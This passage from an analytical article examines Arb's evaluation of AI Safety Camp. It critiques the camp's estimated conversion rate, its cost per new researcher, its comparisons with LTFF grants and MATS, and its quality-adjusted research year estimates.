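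| 7.9% | 8 of 101 tracked participants plausibly changed direction | Arb judged each career correctly |
| 1.6% | 4 pivotal respondents out of 249 participants | The camp converted no non-respondents |

Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable, given the biases in survey data. From that figure, Holton estimated a 70% chance that the camp would convert 5–10% of participants "if AISC would be run as is".

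This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and the 70% is Holton's personal degree of confidence. Holton gives no formula for the range and doesn't say whether the true rate, if it is outside the range, is more likely to be above or below it.

Holton's confidence looks too high. A 70% Wilson interval for 8 out of 101 runs from about 5.6% to 11.2%, which is slightly wider than Holton's range. That interval accounts only for chance, while Holton also had to allow for misjudged careers and changes in the camp. Other evidence could justify a narrower range, but the survey is too weak to narrow it much.

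### Whether the rate applies to later camps

In January 2024, running the camp "as is" meant running it for 130 participants, but the 7.9% comes from three much smaller camps that worked differently. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, commented that the basic problem with Holton and Yagudin's assessment was that it treated all the camps as one thing, when their format, leadership and participants had varied so much.

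Holton, who already trusted the online camps' data more for this reason, replied that it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on camp 8, which was large enough to study alone. Gavin Leech of Arb added that the text could be clearer that the main estimate "probably doesn't generalise". Leaving out the in-person camps gives a cleaner estimate of the past rate, but doesn't show that the rate still holds.

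Habryka, the LTFF's evaluator, thought it did not. He felt good about the fund's grants to early camps but expected substantially less from those after 2021, because the research leads seemed markedly worse. He was therefore unwilling to rely on the camp's past results the way Arb seemed to. Linda Linsefors replied on the funding page for the camp's 11th edition that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so she expected most evaluators to dislike many of the projects and to disagree about which ones. Lucius Bushnaq had a better impression than Habryka. He looked briefly at the projects at camp 9, and they seemed no worse on average than the ones established mentors had proposed at his own camp, the sixth.

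Not all of the tracked camps were good either. Remmelt considered camps 3 and 4 the lowest-quality editions. He was burned out during camp 3, and the pandemic forced camp 4 to move online quickly. Both had very little money. If Arb counted all 32 people accepted to camp 4 and none of them was among the eight conversions, the rate for camps 5 and 6 would be 8 out of 69, or 11.6%. Arb does not say which camps the eight attended. A badly organised camp can still change someone's career, though. JJ Hepburn, who attended camp 3, called it one of the most pivotal moments of his.

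A third influence on the rate is the availability of other programmes. By early 2025, the organisers were telling donors that many others now trained newcomers. If someone who misses the camp can easily join one of those, the camp has less counterfactual impact, even if its quality hasn't changed.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that later camps still convert people. Tristan Williams, a research lead at a later camp, commented on a fundraising page that two team members had gone from interest in AI safety to focusing on it, and that at least one called the project a significant part of that step. Williams had no idea how much of this would have happened anyway. At a rate of 5–10%, a camp the size of the ninth should produce about 7 to 13 conversions, or roughly one for every two to four teams. Two on one team would be unusually many, but people with stories like this are also more likely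 to comment.

### Dividing credit between programmes

Ryan Kidd of MATS commented that when someone has attended several programmes, it is often hard to assign each programme its Shapley value. In game theory, a contributor's Shapley value is its share of the credit, calculated by averaging how much it adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

Suppose someone becomes a researcher only because they attended both the camp and MATS. A counterfactual count credits each programme with one researcher, making two in total, because removing either programme would have meant no new researcher. The Shapley value credits each programme with half. If either programme alone would have been enough, the counterfactual count credits neither, while the Shapley value still credits each with half.

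To calculate these shares, an evaluator has to know what would have happened under every combination of programmes. With the camp, MATS and a course, there are eight combinations, and only one of them happened.

Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it performs its role in a researcher's career, and giving the most money to whichever stage is holding people back. For both the camp and MATS, that role would be to help people who understand the problem become able to do research and attract funding or a job. Linsefors rejected this framework because careers are less linear than it implies. For example, one research lead from the previous edition had returned as an ordinary participant.

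A funder deciding only whether to support the camp can avoid part of this problem. If MATS and the courses will exist regardless, the funder needs to know what the camp adds to them, which a conversion rate tries to measure. The cost figures need more care, because Arb counts only the camp's cost for each new researcher. If the person also needed a place at MATS, the total cost was higher.

Arb promised a second report that would include alumni's views on how to divide the credit, but it does not appear to have come out by December 2026. A year after the first report, the organisers' appeal for the 11th edition relied on job lists, grant totals and testimonials.

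### The cost per researcher

To turn the conversion rate into a cost, Holton and Yagudin use this calculation:

Cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

They take budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 from the organisers' proposals and assume 100 participants a year, not counting research leads. The table below shows their results for 5% and 10%, along with the same calculation for three of the other rates:

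| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Arb labels $6,000 optimistic and $60,000 pessimistic, and its summary gives only the two results in between, $12,000 and $30,000. However, the two budgets pay for different programmes. The cheaper camp costs $6,000–12,000 per researcher and the more expensive one $30,000–60,000. The summary's range covers the gap between these, so it describes neither programme. It would be reasonable if the two budgets were uncertain estimates for the same programme. As it stands, it would suit a camp costing about $120,000–150,000.

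The organisers' smaller budget was $58,000. It paid two organisers for four months, with no stipends for participants and no continuous support for teams after their projects started. The larger budget was $313,000 and paid for a third organiser, six months of work and $185,000 in stipends. Arb uses the same conversion rates for both, which implies that the extra money produces no additional researchers. If that were true, a funder should always choose the smaller budget.

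Linsefors came fairly close to agreeing about the stipends. In a comment on Remmelt's *We don't want to post again* (2025), she calculated that stipends made up 76% of the fully funded budget and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value. On those figures, a dollar spent on the rest of the budget achieves about 13 times as much as a dollar spent on stipends. For example, a $300,000 camp that converts 7.5 people costs $40,000 per person. Without stipends, the camp would cost $72,000, and if it then converted a fifth fewer people, the cost would fall to $12,000 per person. Linsefors still thought stipends were probably worthwhile for participants from low-income countries.

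Arb also divides proposed budgets for future camps by a conversion rate from past ones, without considering what the past camps cost. Camps 4 to 6 had about 30 participants each on average, so Arb assumes the rate would stay the same in a camp three times as large. Remmelt recalled receiving $120,000 in two grants in 2021. If all of that went to camp 6, which 45 people joined, a rate of 7.9% gives about $34,000 per researcher. This estimate is rough, since the money may have covered other work, but it is above Arb's headline range.

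Later camps have been cheaper. The organisers reported raising about $103,000 for the 10th edition, or $10,300–20,600 per researcher on Arb's assumptions. In early 2026, Remmelt Ellen asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for at least $20,000 and up to $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. Costs are lower partly because organisers work for little or nothing, as they did for camp 9, and a funder cannot count on that continuing.

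The participants' time is missing from the calculation too. One former team member recalled working about ten hours a week. If 100 people did that for twelve weeks, they would work 12,000 hours in total, or 1,200–2,400 hours per new researcher. That is roughly seven to fourteen months of full-time work, though those hours also produce some research.

### Comparisons with LTFF grants

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's cost per researcher with grants in the LTFF's public database, because they had no equivalent figure for MATS. Grants that mentioned "upskilling", which support people while they build research skills, averaged $53,000 a year. Arb argues that the camp compares favourably even if every one of these grants created a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded.

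That assumption favours the grants. If only one in five grants created a new researcher, the cost would be $265,000 per researcher. But $53,000 is an annual rate, so a six-month grant would cost $26,500, within the camp's headline range. The camp's most pessimistic estimate, $60,000, is also higher than the LTFF figure. The grants also buy more training, since a year of paid study should take someone further than a few months of part-time work. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that programmes at different career stages are hard to compare.

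Arb also describes a funder's choice between paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year and creating a new one for about $40,000. The $80,000 is a rough calculation from the same database. Arb does not explain the $40,000. It is above Arb's headline range but close to the $38,000 that a $300,000 budget gives at a conversion rate of 7.9%.

The new researcher still needs a salary. If a university, company or government pays it, the original funder gets the later research for "free", as Arb puts it. If the original funder pays, the new researcher's project has to displace another one. Arb originally compared the new project with the next most valuable one, but a commenter pointed out that it would displace the weakest project the funder would otherwise have supported, and Holton agreed. Suppose a funder can afford three projects, worth 10, 8 and 5. A new project worth 9 would displace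 the one worth 5, for a gain of 4, while a new project worth 4 wouldn't be funded and so would add nothing.

Kidd called the comparison between $80,000 and $40,000 a false equivalence "if you can't have one without the other". Funders need someone to train good independent researchers before they can keep paying them, and the training achieves little if nobody will pay the researchers afterwards. Kidd thought a lack of training and mentorship limited the supply of researchers more than a lack of money did, and that giving all of MATS's money to the LTFF for independent researchers would have substantially less impact. Linsefors was less sure about this, but noted that, if true, it would be a reason to give more to both MATS and the camp.

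Kidd also questioned how Arb used salaries. Arb distinguishes programmes that "push" people into the field by training them from jobs that "pull" them in with pay. It estimates that pulling costs far more, with base salaries of $200,000–300,000 at some private organisations. But many MATS participants had turned down well-paid industry work for stipends of $30–50 an hour because they wanted to work on AI safety. Attracting researchers like them may cost much less than the market salary.

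Holton and Yagudin observe that many open questions in AI safety have no funded researchers working on them, but they do not claim to know whether the field is short of researchers or money. By early 2025, AI Safety Camp was telling donors that the bottlenecks had moved to salary funding and the management of organisations. It argued for keeping the camp going anyway, because new people would be needed later and restarting a closed programme would cost more than maintaining it.

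The funding situation has since changed again. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* confirms that the organisation replaced the LTFF with a new fund, which Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says launched in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers explains that they had other valuable work to do and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally complicated. Other funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies, so the managers were not leaving because the field lacked money. If that money arrives, the funding shortage that worried Arb will matter less, and the mentor shortage that worried Kidd will matter more.

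The new fund typically makes grants of $10,000–150,000, so a funder could repeat Arb's comparison with more recent data. The managers thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so they did not pass on the old name. Habryka, one of the managers, had been similarly reluctant to judge later camps by the record of earlier ones.

### Quality-adjusted research years

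A commenter on the assessment pointed Holton to a way of comparing the camp with other training programmes. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had estimated the benefits of several programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The work must also be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The Center counts a year of work that differs from this standard as more or less than one QARY.

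In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Holton assumed that each new researcher would contribute 10 QARYs and cost $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker replied that this was much too optimistic, for two reasons. The Center values a research engineer at only a tenth of a research scientist, and it treats research as losing 20% of its value with each year of delay. At that discount rate, even an endless career is worth only 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years of present research, so nobody could contribute 10. A ten-year career is worth:

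1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 4.5 years

Holton then assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the engineers, which brought the estimate down to about 75. He added that newcomers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would roughly halve the figure again, since 0.8³ is 0.51:

| Step | Calculation | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
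| Ten full years for $30,000 | 10 ÷ 0.03 | 333 |
| Discount later years by 20% a year | × 0.45 | 150 |
| Count only the half who become scientists | × 0.5 | 75 |
| Allow three years before they start | × 0.51 | 38 |

All of these figures use a cost of $30,000 per researcher. The last one would be about 96 at $12,000 and 19 at $60,000.

The Center's final estimate for MLSS, a machine learning safety course for undergraduates, was 19, not close to 333 as Holton had thought. The estimate close to 333 was the 340 for undergraduate research stipends. The revised 75 would put the camp above MLSS and below a university student group, which the Center estimated at 140. But Holton never adjusted for the new researchers' ability or the relevance of their work. Those two adjustments raised the Center's estimate for MLSS from 270 to 1,000, before discounting and other factors reduced it to 19.
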